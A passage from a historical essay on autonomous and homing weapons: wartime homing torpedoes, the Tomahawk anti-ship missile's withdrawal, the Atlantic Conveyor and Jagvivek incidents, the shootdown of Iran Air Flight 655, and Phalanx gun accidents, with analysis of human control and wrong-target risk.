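According to the 1943 log, crews had fired 71 T5s and claimed 40 hits by 1 December. Nine more had failed: five ran without leaving the tube, three exploded early, and one of the failures killed a man. The list of claimed sinkings includes an unidentified submarine, which could have been an enemy boat or a German one. Even so, the command noted "great confidence in this weapon" among operational crews and planned to give each submarine more T5s.

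That confidence may have rested partly on bad data. A crew that had dived and stopped its engines could not see what the torpedo hit. British intelligence noted that a T5 could explode without hitting anything, for example in a ship's wake, near a depth charge or while sinking at the end of its run. The order to dive and stop engines protected the submarine, but it made it harder for the navy to learn how well the torpedo worked.

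Allied escorts used noise-making decoys, which the torpedo's seeker was poor at telling apart from a ship. The British thought that a decoy on each side of the stern protected a ship much better than a single one. Several German crews reported strange sounds over the propeller noise, such as a rattle or a "singing note", and their command suspected decoys but thought it too early to order a response. A ship could also outrun the torpedo. According to a US Navy report archived on ibiblio, a homing torpedo's own noise grows rapidly with speed and drowns out the target, so designers must sacrifice some speed for a longer homing range.

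### The Mark 24

In late 1941 the US Navy asked for a small homing torpedo that aircraft could drop on submerged submarines. The resulting Mark 24, nicknamed Fido, sank its first submarine on 14 May 1943, according to the Naval Submarine League, and 37 by the end of the war. Its seeker was a danger to Allied ships, though not to the aircraft that dropped it, because the ships often hunted the same submarine and made far more noise than it did.

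The engineers dealt with this by limiting how far the torpedo could rise. A Mark 24 circled at a fixed depth until it picked up a strong enough sound, then steered by its hydrophones. If it rose above a depth of about 40 feet, its depth control took over again and kept it from climbing towards a ship. WW2DB's *Mark 24 file photo* gives the limit as 30 feet, but the sources agree on how it worked and its purpose.

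The torpedo's depth ceiling protected friendly surface ships using only a measurement of water pressure, which was easy with the technology of 1942. But the ceiling also protected German submarines on the surface, and it did not protect Allied submarines below it. Allied aircraft also followed a rule not to drop homing torpedoes when working with surface ships that were hunting submarines. Incidents still occurred. The Naval Submarine League reports that one of these torpedoes chased the British aircraft carrier HMS Biter.

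The Mark 24's small size also limited the harm it could do. It carried 92 pounds of explosive and travelled at 12 knots for about 15 minutes, so a torpedo that homed in on the wrong vessel could chase it for only about five kilometres and had one chance to hit it.

American engineers later adapted the same weapon into the Mark 27, which submarines fired at escorts. It had to attack surface ships and spare the submarine below, so the engineers replaced the depth ceiling with a depth floor. The two torpedoes used essentially the same seeker against opposite kinds of target, and relied mainly on a depth switch to avoid their own side. Submarines fired 106 Mark 27s at escorts and scored 33 hits.

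### Why navies kept these weapons

No navy gave up the weapon in any of these cases, and accidents explain only some of the limits. The Hague rules followed losses at sea, and the German order to keep the tube secured followed an accident on board. But the T5's straight run and the Mark 24's ceiling were part of the design. The Naval Submarine League describes avoiding the launching vessel and other friendly forces as a basic requirement for any homing torpedo. Engineers could foresee the danger from the way the seeker worked.

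It probably helped that these limits made the weapons only slightly less useful. A torpedo could run straight for half a minute and still be useful against most targets, and an anti-submarine weapon lost relatively few opportunities by staying deep. The Hague negotiators were asking navies to give up more. An effective time limit on anchored mines would have weakened minefields that navies wanted to keep dangerous for months, and the Convention didn't impose one.

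Torpedoes and mines also endangered different people. A T5 that turned round would kill the crew that had fired it, and a Mark 24 that climbed too high could sink an Allied destroyer. Drifting mines often killed neutral sailors and fishermen, who had no say in naval weapon design. Navies therefore had a much stronger reason to fix the torpedoes, which may explain why the rules for torpedoes were stricter.

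The US Navy later combined the two weapons in CAPTOR, a deep-water mine fielded in 1979 that released a homing torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) considers the risk of an unintended engagement extremely low, because the mine ignored surface ships and there were no civilian objects at that depth. Friendly and allied submarines would also know where the minefields were and avoid them. The 1907 Convention also relied on warnings, but it addressed them to all shipowners. A neutral submarine would have lacked this protection unless someone told its crew where the mines were.

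## Anti-ship missiles and the withdrawal of the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, 1982–1994

A radar-guided anti-ship missile homes in on a ship much as the torpedoes of the Second World War did, but it travels far faster and can reach targets well beyond the horizon. The crew that fires it often can't see the target and relies on a reported position, which is out of date by the time the missile arrives. The US Navy's longest-range missile of this kind, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), entered service in 1982 and was out of service by the end of 1994. The Navy did fear that an autonomous missile would hit the wrong ship, but that fear probably explains only part of the withdrawal.

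### How the missile finds a ship

Before launch, the crew loads the target's expected position into the missile. For most of the flight, the missile uses inertial navigation, in which a computer works out the missile's position from its measured accelerations and turns. The radar stays off because its pulses could warn the target.

Near the target's expected position, the seeker switches on and sends out pulses. The time an echo takes to return gives the distance to an object, and the direction of the antenna gives its bearing. If the echo comes from inside the search area the crew set and is about as strong as one from a ship of the right size, the seeker locks on and the missile steers towards the object.

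Radar seekers are good at finding large metal objects but poor at telling them apart. A ship usually reflects much more radar energy from its side than from its bow, so a freighter lying side-on can return a stronger echo than an aircraft carrier pointing straight at the seeker. Warships under attack turn end-on to weaken their echo and fire chaff, clouds of thin metallic strips that produce a large false echo.

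### The Atlantic Conveyor

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine Super Étendard jets fired two French-made Exocet anti-ship missiles at the British carrier group east of the islands. The missiles hit the Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship that the British government had requisitioned to carry aircraft and stores. The official despatch in The London Gazette (1982) lists the dead as three naval ratings and nine Merchant Navy officers and men, including the ship's master, Captain Ian North. Think Defence, a British blog that quotes the Board of Inquiry into the loss, reports that 137 of the 149 people on board survived, and that nine of the twelve victims died after entering the water. The burning ship sank three days later.

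The government explained the loss of the Atlantic Conveyor in April 1983, after the MP Tam Dalyell asked how the British had deflected missiles aimed at the carrier Hermes. According to Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament, a defence minister replied that ships had taken the usual measures, including chaff. He said the missiles did not lock on to any of the warships and instead found the Atlantic Conveyor near the limit of their search area. He did not say outright that the chaff had diverted them. A diary extract from the frigate Brilliant, which Think Defence reproduces, comes closer to saying this, reporting that the chaff worked for a second and then the missiles locked on again.

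The most detailed account is a later reconstruction on the website *Atlantic Conveyor*, which presents research by Gordon Brooks. It plots the positions of the ships and missiles and concludes that the pilots most probably aimed at Hermes. They had flown in low and climbed twice to check briefly with their own radar. The second time, they saw one small ship with two large ones behind it, and they chose the largest. Hermes and the Atlantic Conveyor were on the same course at that moment, so both were at the same angle to the radar, and Hermes was bigger.

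The ships had about three minutes to manoeuvre before the missiles arrived. Hermes turned her bow towards the missiles, as the Ministry of Defence advised. The container ship Atlantic Conveyor needed to show them her stern, because her forward hold was full of cluster bombs, but on an order from Hermes she turned until she was almost side-on. The Exocets switched on their seekers about five miles from where Hermes had been, and may have followed chaff at first. When they searched again, Atlantic Conveyor would have given the larger radar echo.

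The reconstruction suggests that somebody changed an instruction to swing 40 degrees to port into an order to steer course 040. This is an informed guess; neither the admiral in command nor the captain of Hermes could explain the course when Brooks consulted them. The turn itself is better established, because the Board of Inquiry recorded that both missiles struck the rear left side of the ship while she was turning to port. Some of the board's witness statements remain closed to the public, according to The National Archives' catalogue entry *Operation Corporate, Falkland Conflict*.

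If the reconstruction is right, this was an unintended engagement that helped the attacker. The Atlantic Conveyor was carrying military helicopters and ammunition, so it was a legitimate target even though the pilots had not chosen it. The ship sank with ten helicopters, so British marines had to cross the islands on foot. The attack gave Argentina little reason to trust the Exocet less.

Chaff could endanger other ships in the area because it misled the missiles without stopping them. An Exocet that flew through a cloud of chaff and kept searching could hit whatever large ship it found next. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the seekers could have distinguished the Atlantic Conveyor from a neutral container ship in the same place.

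### The Jagvivek

The Harpoon that killed a crewman on the Indian freighter Jagvivek in December 1988 was operating in much easier conditions. Nobody was jamming it or firing decoys at it. The Navy knew the position of its target, a hulk, and a notice to mariners had closed several thousand square miles of ocean around it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Missile Kills Merchant Ship's Crewman*.

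The dead man was a 36-year-old civilian. The Indian embassy also reported several injuries, which the Los Angeles Times could not confirm. The freighter reached Honolulu under her own power. The explanation that the missile's seeker homed in on the wrong ship comes from the Navy's first statement, issued before its inquiry had any findings. A Navy spokesman left it to the inquiry to determine whether anyone had searched the area before the launch and whether the captain's account of the warning was right.

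Whoever was right about the warning, the accident shows how little margin for error there was. The Navy had a fixed target and a closed range, yet the missile still hit a freighter near its path. The TASM carried a very similar seeker almost four times as far, towards ships that would be moving.

### A missile with a search pattern

The Tomahawk, now known mainly as a land-attack missile, began as an anti-ship weapon. A history published by the U.S. Naval Institute credits Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the head of the Navy in the early 1970s, with pushing for a long-range missile alongside the shorter-ranged Harpoon. He insisted on a diameter of 21 inches so that submarines could launch it from their torpedo tubes. The Navy first installed the missile on the destroyer Merrill in October 1982 to evaluate it at sea, then on the battleship New Jersey in March 1983. Submarines began carrying it the same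 year.

The TASM had a 1,000-pound warhead and flew at Mach 0.75. *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, a reference page on the missile family, gives its range as 250 nautical miles. The land-attack versions navigated by comparing the terrain with a stored map, a method that does not work over water, so the TASM used a guidance system much like the Harpoon's.

The crew fired the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile in the general direction of the target. Some distance short of the target's expected position, the missile began to weave from side to side, using a passive receiver to detect the radars of enemy ships and an active radar to find a ship and lock on. It then dropped to just above the waves. It could still climb briefly for a better fix, or change course to approach from an unexpected direction, before hitting the ship from the side or diving on it from above.

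The passive receiver could in principle help distinguish a warship from a merchant vessel, since military radars differ from merchant navigation radars. But it could not detect a warship that kept its radars off, as a captain trying to hide might well do.

According to CNAS, if the missile found nothing at the end of its outbound flight, it searched an area wide enough to include everywhere the target could have gone since launch. CNAS calls the TASM a "bounded search weapon" and classifies it as autonomous, but classifies the Harpoon as only semi-autonomous. This distinction is debatable because a TASM crew also had a particular enemy ship in mind. But during a wide search the missile might find ships that nobody had known about at launch. The Navy never used the TASM in combat, so there is no record of how often it would have selected the right target.

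### How far a ship can move in half an hour

A warship's radar can't detect a ship at 250 miles because the earth curves away beneath the beam. By the usual rule of thumb, an antenna 100 feet above the water can detect a ship 50 feet high at only about 21 nautical miles. Anything farther away is an over-the-horizon target, which someone else, such as the crew of a helicopter or patrol aircraft, has to find and report. The target keeps moving while they report it and the firing ship plans the shot.

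Suppose the target can make v knots, the sighting is t hours old at launch, and the missile covers R nautical miles at u knots. When the missile arrives, the target may be anywhere in a circle of area

A = π[v(t + R/u)]².

At Mach 0.75 near sea level, or about 500 knots, a missile takes half an hour to fly 250 nautical miles. A 30-knot ship can move 15 nautical miles in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 700 square nautical miles. If the sighting is already an hour old at launch, the ship may have moved 45 nautical miles by the time the missile arrives, and the circle grows ninefold, to about 6,400 square nautical miles.

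The search-area model given earlier can turn this into a probability of attacking the wrong ship. This example assumes one merchant ship for every 500 square nautical miles, a seeker that locks onto a merchant ship as readily as a warship, and a target that is equally likely to be anywhere in the circle. If the circle holds m merchant ships on average and the missile comes across the ships in random order, the chance that the missile meets the target first is (1 − e^−m)/m. The density is invented, so the results are only an illustration.

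| Shot | Time since the sighting | Circle (square nautical miles) | Merchant ships in it, on average | Chance that the first ship found is the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpoon at full range, fresh sighting | 6 minutes | 28 | 0.06 | 97% |
| TASM at full range, fresh sighting | 30 minutes | 700 | 1.4 | 54% |
| TASM at full range, hour-old sighting | 90 minutes | 6,400 | 13 | 8% |

These figures are too pessimistic in one respect. Ships often hold their course, so a crew that knew the target's course could aim at its most likely position and have the missile search there first. But a busy strait would have many more merchant ships than assumed in the table.

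Checking the area beforehand is of limited help because merchant ships move too. A freighter at 15 knots covers 7.5 miles in half an hour. To be sure that none could enter the 700-square-mile circle during the flight, the attacker would have to confirm that a circle of about 1,600 square miles was empty at launch. If the target sighting is an hour old at launch, the area that must have been empty at the time of the sighting is about 14,300 square miles.

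The missile might also fail to find anything. If its radar covered a strip 10 miles wide (another invented figure), searching the smaller circle would take about nine minutes and the larger one about 77. A missile fired near its maximum range would not have had enough fuel for the longer search.

An old sighting could lead to an attack on the wrong ship or a wasted missile. A patrol aircraft that stayed near the target could reduce both risks by updating the target's position and identifying the ships around it. But its crew would have to survive close to an enemy fleet, which removed much of the advantage of firing from 250 miles away.

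### Why the Navy withdrew the missile

The best evidence for the fear of hitting the wrong ship is one officer's recollection. Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on the TASM in the 1980s, told Scharre for the book *Army of None* (2018) that it was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". He remembered a lack of confidence in how the situation around the target would change while the missile was in flight. The missile couldn't reliably tell an enemy ship from a merchant ship in its path, and the risk of hitting a merchant ship rose as the search widened. That risk might have been acceptable in an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, but in any lesser conflict permission to fire was unlikely.

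He gave another reason, unrelated to merchant ships. A missile that found no target was lost, and missiles were expensive and he did not have many. He would have wanted to know that something was there before firing, whatever the missile could do by itself at the end of its flight.

McGrath's account is good evidence of how officers trained on the weapon saw it, but weaker evidence of why the Navy withdrew it. He describes why a captain would hesitate to fire, not how the Navy decided what to keep. He was also looking back over more than 20 years. Scharre concludes only that the TASM may help explain why militaries have built so few weapons of this type.

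Later histories put less emphasis on the danger to merchant ships. The U.S. Naval Institute says that the fleet could not yet identify and target ships several hundred miles away, and that a fast ship could move a long way during the flight of a subsonic missile. Identifying a target includes telling it apart from merchant ships, but the rest of the explanation is about missing the enemy. CNAS doesn't say why the TASM left service, and its example of a weapon that the US gave up as too risky is a land-attack munition. None of these accounts quotes a Navy order or report that gives a reason for the withdrawal.

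Targeting problems alone do not explain why the Navy withdrew the TASM when it did. The seeker was no worse at telling ships apart in 1994 than in 1982. CIMSEC's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 2* points out that a war with the Soviet Union could have involved fighting in congested waters such as the Mediterranean and the Baltic. The Navy bought and deployed the missile anyway, so something else must have changed by the early 1990s.

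The most obvious change was the end of the Soviet threat. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and a war against it was the only one in which, on McGrath's account, commanders might have accepted the risk of hitting the wrong ship. In the smaller crises that remained, they were unlikely to get permission to fire. The end of the Soviet threat and the fear of hitting the wrong ship are therefore compatible explanations, since the fear had limited the missile to a single use that largely disappeared with the Soviet Union.

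Meanwhile, the land-attack Tomahawk had become popular with presidents. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that the Navy launched 297 of them in the 1991 Gulf War, of which 282 got safely into flight. In January 1993 three destroyers fired another 45 at a site near Baghdad that American officials described as a nuclear fabrication plant, and in June the Navy used more against the headquarters of Iraqi intelligence. The anti-ship and land-attack versions used the same launchers, and a cruiser or destroyer with the early armoured boxes had room for only eight Tomahawks, so each anti-ship missile took the place of a land-attack one.

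According to *Tomahawk*, a profile of the missile by the think tank CSIS, the Navy took all its TASMs off warships in 1994 and later converted them to a newer version. The conversion shows that the Navy had a use for the missiles in another role, but it proves little about why the Navy withdrew them. The Navy could have converted them even if it had withdrawn them simply because it thought they were too dangerous.

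Also in 1994, according to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, the contractor Hughes began work on a Tomahawk for use against both ships and land targets. It was to have an imaging seeker, which would compare its images with stored pictures of targets. The options included a data link for changing the target in flight and "autonomous target acquisition" by the seeker. The programme ended in May 1996 because it cost too much. The Navy would probably not have considered such a missile if it had turned against long-range anti-ship missiles or against machines choosing targets. The better seeker and the data link do suggest, however, that the engineers knew what had been wrong with the old missile.

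The timing also does not suggest that the Navy withdrew the TASM in reaction to an accident. A Harpoon hit the Jagvivek and killed a sailor six years before the TASM left the fleet, and the Navy kept the Harpoon. It therefore did not simply respond to the death by withdrawing the weapons that carried the seeker. Keeping the Harpoon fits McGrath's account reasonably well, since that missile gives a target and the ships around it only a few minutes to move.

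On balance, the risk of hitting the wrong ship seems to be one reason officers valued the TASM so little, but the end of the Soviet threat and the demand for land-attack missiles better explain why the Navy withdrew it when it did. This judgement is based more on the timing of events than on testimony, and a Navy memorandum from 1993 or 1994 could overturn it.

### The return of long-range missiles

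After 1994 the Navy relied on the Harpoon, which has a range of 67 nautical miles according to Scharre's book. It became interested in longer-range anti-ship missiles again as China built up its fleet. In 2016 the Navy asked for $434 million to begin modifying 245 land-attack Tomahawks to hit ships up to 1,000 nautical miles away, according to CSIS. In June 2025 the Taipei Times reported that destroyers would start to receive the resulting missile, the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, by late September. Admiral Daryl Caudle, who then led US Fleet Forces Command, saw it as a "game-changer" against a Chinese fleet that outnumbered his own. The anti-ship Tomahawk thus came back because the Navy again faced a large opposing fleet, which is some further support for the view that the loss of such an opponent had helped to end the original missile's service.

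Targeting is harder at the new distance. A flight of 1,000 nautical miles at Mach 0.75 takes about two hours, during which a 30-knot ship could move 60 miles. Even if the ship were sighted at the moment of launch, the circle in which it could be found would cover about 11,300 square miles, 16 times the area for the TASM.

The main difference is that people can now communicate with the missile. When Scharre asked McGrath what he would most like in a future weapon, McGrath chose a data link over autonomy. The Tomahawk has had a data link since 2004. Operators can redirect the land-attack version by satellite to any of 15 alternative targets or to new coordinates, and its camera can send pictures back. The Maritime Strike Tomahawk derives from a version with improved communications.

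With a link, the size of the circle depends on the time since the last update instead of the time since launch. If the missile receives the target's position ten minutes before it arrives, a 30-knot ship can move only five miles in that time, and the circle shrinks from 11,300 square miles to about 80. This works only while an aircraft, satellite or ship is still watching the target and the signal gets through. A position update also doesn't identify a freighter that has sailed close to the target.

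How the Maritime Strike Tomahawk finally selects its target is not public. *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* says only that the missile has a seeker for moving targets at sea and that details are not available. CIMSEC considers the Tomahawk a fairly poor anti-ship missile because it is subsonic and can't manoeuvre sharply at the end of its flight. A ship would therefore have to fire more of them in each attack, and each additional missile could lock on to the wrong ship.

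The Navy and Air Force developed the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Scharre gives its range as up to 500 nautical miles. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, says it combines several kinds of sensor with a data link and jam-resistant satellite navigation, and can find a specific ship within a large group. The crew defines the target in advance, and the missile is supposed to be able to find it with only rough information about the target's position.

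If this works as described, it deals with the TASM's main weakness, because the LRASM looks for a ship that matches a particular description rather than one in roughly the right place. In the model, the new missile lowers q, the chance of accepting a wrong ship, whereas the data link reduces the area. This account of the missile still comes from its manufacturer, Lockheed, which has changed it. According to Scharre, the company's website used the word "autonomous" three times until a New York Times article in November 2014 raised concerns about the missile. Lockheed then replaced the word with "semiautonomous" in several places and explained more clearly what the guidance did.

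Whether the LRASM is semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's sense depends on how well its sensors can recognise the ship the crew selected. The crew can check the missile's target while the data link works. Lockheed also advertises the missile for use when the enemy has jammed the link and the missile must identify the target with its own sensors.

In July 2024, a US Navy F/A-18F used an LRASM to help sink the decommissioned assault ship Tarawa during an exercise, according to a Navy statement quoted in National Security Journal's *Warship Goes Down for the Count*. The Tarawa was a hulk, like the Harpoon's target in 1988, and the crews knew where she was. The exercise did not settle how well the missile can handle the harder task of finding one warship in a shipping lane, using an old report of its position, with the data link jammed.

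## Ship defence systems: Iran Air Flight 655 and the Phalanx accidents, 1988–1996

A warship has very little time to respond to an anti-ship missile. By a rule of thumb for radar range, an antenna 100 feet above the water can detect a missile flying 16 feet above the waves at about 17 nautical miles. At 600 knots, the missile covers that distance in a little over 100 seconds. A crew that spent 15 seconds checking and approving each shot would need two minutes to approve one shot at each of eight missiles.

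Confusion can use up much of this time. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet mistakenly attacked the American frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 crew members. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, an officer noticed the jet changing course at 21:07, but nobody could find the captain. At 21:08 the crew asked the pilot to identify himself, just as he was firing his second Exocet missile. They then put the ship's Phalanx, a gun built to shoot down missiles, in standby. A lookout reported an incoming missile at 21:09, but the report did not reach the officer directing the ship's weapons.

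Navies wanted defences that could still work when crews had very little time to react, so they built some that can fire without waiting for a human decision.

### Automatic operation

Aegis, which American cruisers began to carry in the 1980s, connects a powerful radar to computers, displays and the ship's weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Shielding U.S. Warships* explains that people normally decide what to shoot at, but the crew can let the computers control the weapons. CNAS describes this automatic mode as a way to cope with raids too large for human operators. The operators can override it and quickly take back control, so Aegis in this mode is a supervised autonomous weapon.

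A crew can also automate only part of the work. Operators enter rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, and the system applies them to whatever its radar tracks. The rules in use on the cruiser Vincennes on 3 July 1988 appear in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the report of an inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. One rule labelled unidentified aircraft as "assumed enemy" if they flew above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more. Another queried aircraft once a minute using identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio exchange that lets an aircraft show it is friendly. Rules like these do not fire weapons, but the labels they produce can influence the people who decide whether to fire.

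Phalanx is the last layer of a ship's defence and has its own radar. Fandom's *Phalanx CIWS* describes it as a six-barrelled 20 mm gun that entered service in 1980. The Los Angeles Times says it has an effective range of about one mile and fires 3,000 rounds a minute. A missile travelling at 600 knots covers that mile in about five seconds, which is too short for anyone to meaningfully check a target. The gun can fire some 250 rounds in that time.

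The crew therefore controls a Phalanx mainly by deciding when it may fire. The Stark's Phalanx was in standby. On the Vincennes, one Phalanx was out of order and the other was in an automatic mode against air targets, but "hold fire" was switched on. When a missile approached the battleship Missouri in 1991, her crew switched all four of her Phalanx guns from standby to "auto-engage", according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*.

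### The shooting down of Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery were fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The cruiser's helicopter had reported gunfire from the boats, and the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight. American commanders had warned that Iran might attack over the 4 July weekend. Iran had recently moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft shared.

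Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 with 290 people on board, took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at about 06:47 GMT. The Vincennes detected it almost at once from 47 nautical miles away. An operator labelled the plane "unknown, assumed enemy", following the task force's orders for aircraft coming from Iran. The petty officer responsible for identification checked an airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes after any scheduled departure.

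The airliner's transponder was sending code 6760 in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. The petty officer reported seeing code 1100 in Mode II, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14 to the control room, and a colleague labelled the aircraft's symbol "F-14" on the large screen.

According to the Department of Defense, this code most likely came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The petty officer had selected the airliner on his display, but his IFF unit accepted replies only from an area that he had to move by hand. That area stayed over the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a signal from the runway to the ship. The main Aegis computers, which matched IFF replies to radar tracks, never recorded a Mode II reply from the airliner.

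At 06:51 the crew of the Vincennes told their superiors that they would fire on the aircraft at 20 miles unless it turned away. The task force commander agreed but told them to warn the aircraft first. An officer in the control room jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. At about the same time, a round jammed in one of the ship's two main guns. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell to the floor.

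The Vincennes broadcast warnings on military and civilian emergency frequencies, but nobody on the airliner replied. The investigators thought the pilots were probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the civilian emergency frequency. They also found that the Navy's standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

Rogers did not fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, because the ship had detected no radar signals from it that would have confirmed an attack. Sometime after it came within 15 miles, another petty officer began reporting that it was descending, and towards the end he was shouting. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, and two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later. They hit the airliner eight miles from the ship, killing everyone on board.

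| | What crew members reported or believed | What the recordings and charts showed |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | F-14, based on a military IFF code | Code 6760 in Mode III throughout |
| Altitude | Descending, to about 7,800 feet | Climbing steadily, to 13,500 feet |
| Speed | About 445 knots | About 380 knots |
| Route | Veering towards the American ships | Within the 20-mile-wide airway, 3.4 miles from its centre line |

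The Department of Defense found that the figure of 7,800 feet came from an operator who was remembering the airliner's altitude as it fell into the sea, 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

### A human decision on machine data

Rogers chose the target and the missiles hit it, so the shootdown resulted from a wrong human decision based on machine data. Under the ship's standing orders, only he and his tactical action officer could authorise firing, but other people had to complete the launch sequence at their consoles. One operator asked for a guidance radar more than 20 times while the officer who had to approve the request kept pressing the wrong buttons. None of the steps in the sequence required anyone to check again what the aircraft was.

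Aegis measured the altitude correctly. The console in front of the officer advising Rogers on air defence would have shown the aircraft climbing, but he did not look at it. He told the investigators that he had reacted to reports from people he knew to be reliable. Rogers was focused on the gunboats, so he relied on this officer in turn. The large screen could not show altitude as it changed.

Navy medical experts suggested that the petty officer who reported the descent was convinced an F-14 was attacking and, under stress, unconsciously changed the data to fit. They called this scenario fulfilment. The investigators also considered simpler explanations. He might have called out only the shrinking range, which others took for altitude, or he might have confused the two himself.

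The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it would have been decisive. He thought even the F-14 label was not critical, because without it the aircraft would still have been "assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it in much the same way. If Crowe was right, the presumption that an unidentified aircraft from Iran was an enemy did more harm than any single misreading. The airliner's pilots had seven minutes to disprove that presumption and probably did not know that they needed to.

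The crew of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, had much of the same information. Two of them thought the aircraft was carrying pilgrims to the hajj, though the officer in charge of the ship's weapons did not recall hearing this. The captain judged the aircraft no threat to his ship, partly because of its course and the lack of radar signals. His decision was easier than Rogers's because the aircraft was not flying straight at him and he was not fighting gunboats, but it still weakens Crowe's argument that Rogers had no other prudent choice.

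The military was investigating its own people, and some of the inquiry's conclusions deserve more trust than others. The recorded data is strong evidence, particularly because it contradicted the Pentagon's first account. Crowe had initially said the plane was diving and outside its usual air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Whether the crew was to blame is more a matter of opinion. Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) also includes a covering memorandum instructing Crist to withdraw an administrative censure he had reported.

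Before the report came out, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* wrote that Navy leaders had feared for the reputation of Aegis, but that the leaked findings blamed its operators. Fogarty concluded that the system had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. But the crew was not solely to blame, because two design features made its mistakes easier to make and harder to notice. The large screen did not show live altitude, and the IFF unit did not follow the selected aircraft.

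This does not mean that Aegis should have made the decision. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. Rogers had announced that he would fire at 20 miles but then waited for more than a minute, so a program following his rule would have destroyed the airliner sooner. CNAS blames the attack on cognitive overload and argues that better software for combining data might have prevented it. Such software would have helped Rogers by showing him that the aircraft was climbing, and it would not have needed the power to fire.

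The downing of Flight 655 is strong evidence that requiring a human decision does not by itself prevent a wrong attack. The person deciding also needs enough time and attention to question what others report. Rogers had less than four minutes after learning of the aircraft, and he spent most of that time on another battle. His crew distrusted or ignored accurate data, the reverse of the automation bias that later contributed to the Patriot accidents of 2003.

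### Three accidents with Phalanx guns

The accidents with Phalanx guns did far less damage, but their causes are harder to establish. On 11 October 1989, the amphibious ships El Paso and Iwo Jima were on a gunnery exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. The Navy said that projectiles or fragments from the El Paso's Phalanx killed the Iwo Jima's navigator and injured another sailor on board. In its first statement, it did not say what mode the gun was in or why it had fired towards another ship.

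If the gun was tracking the Iwo Jima or some other object that nobody had picked out, it selected the wrong target. If it fired without a command, it malfunctioned. It may also have fired at the correct target while the Iwo Jima was behind it. The four kinds of accident don't cover that case well, because neither a person nor a machine chose the wrong target. A gun that fires 50 rounds a second sends many of them past its target, whereas a missile usually has one warhead that explodes in one place.

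The accident involving the frigate Jarrett and the battleship Missouri is the most doubtful. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at the Missouri while she was bombarding targets in Kuwait. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm* says that flares and chaff confused the missile, which crossed close behind the battleship before the British destroyer Gloucester shot it down. WW2DB's *25 Feb 1991* says in one line that the Jarrett accidentally damaged the Missouri that day, but does not explain how.

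The War Zone, however, says that the Jarrett did not fire her Phalanx at the missile, which was out of range. Both statements could be true if the gun fired at something else, plausibly the Missouri's chaff, which was close to the battleship. In that case the gun selected the wrong target, and rounds that went through or past the chaff hit the Missouri. But this is an inference, and the evidence for the accident itself is thin. These accounts do not establish what mode the gun was in or whether there were any casualties.

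On 4 June 1996, during the multinational RIMPAC exercise in the Pacific, an American A-6E Intruder from the aircraft carrier Independence was towing a target for gunnery practice. The Phalanx of the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down the aircraft instead of the target, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. Both crew members survived without serious injuries.

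The gun seems to have wrongly selected the aircraft instead of the target it was towing on a cable. Towed targets are difficult for an automatic gun because the aircraft moves in the same direction as the target and is larger. But a person may have contributed by giving permission to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range. The crew controls a Phalanx mainly by deciding when to release it, so a mistake in that decision matters a great deal even if the gun then picks the target.

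### What the navies changed

The investigation of Flight 655 led to proposals that dealt closely with what had gone wrong in the control room:

- **Displays:** Fogarty wanted crews to be able to put altitude on the large screen, and Crowe suggested showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Fogarty also asked the Navy to find a way to make the IFF unit follow the aircraft an operator had selected.
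- **Training:** Crews were to practise telling airliners from attackers. In live missile exercises, for example, some target drones could fly like airliners, with suitable IFF codes, close to simulated enemies.
- **Organisation:** The officer advising the captain on air defence would no longer also have to act as a radio operator, and the Vincennes was to strengthen the post of the officer who coordinated air defence below him.
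- **Orders:** Crist said he would correct the guidance that every aircraft coming from Iran was an assumed enemy. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement.

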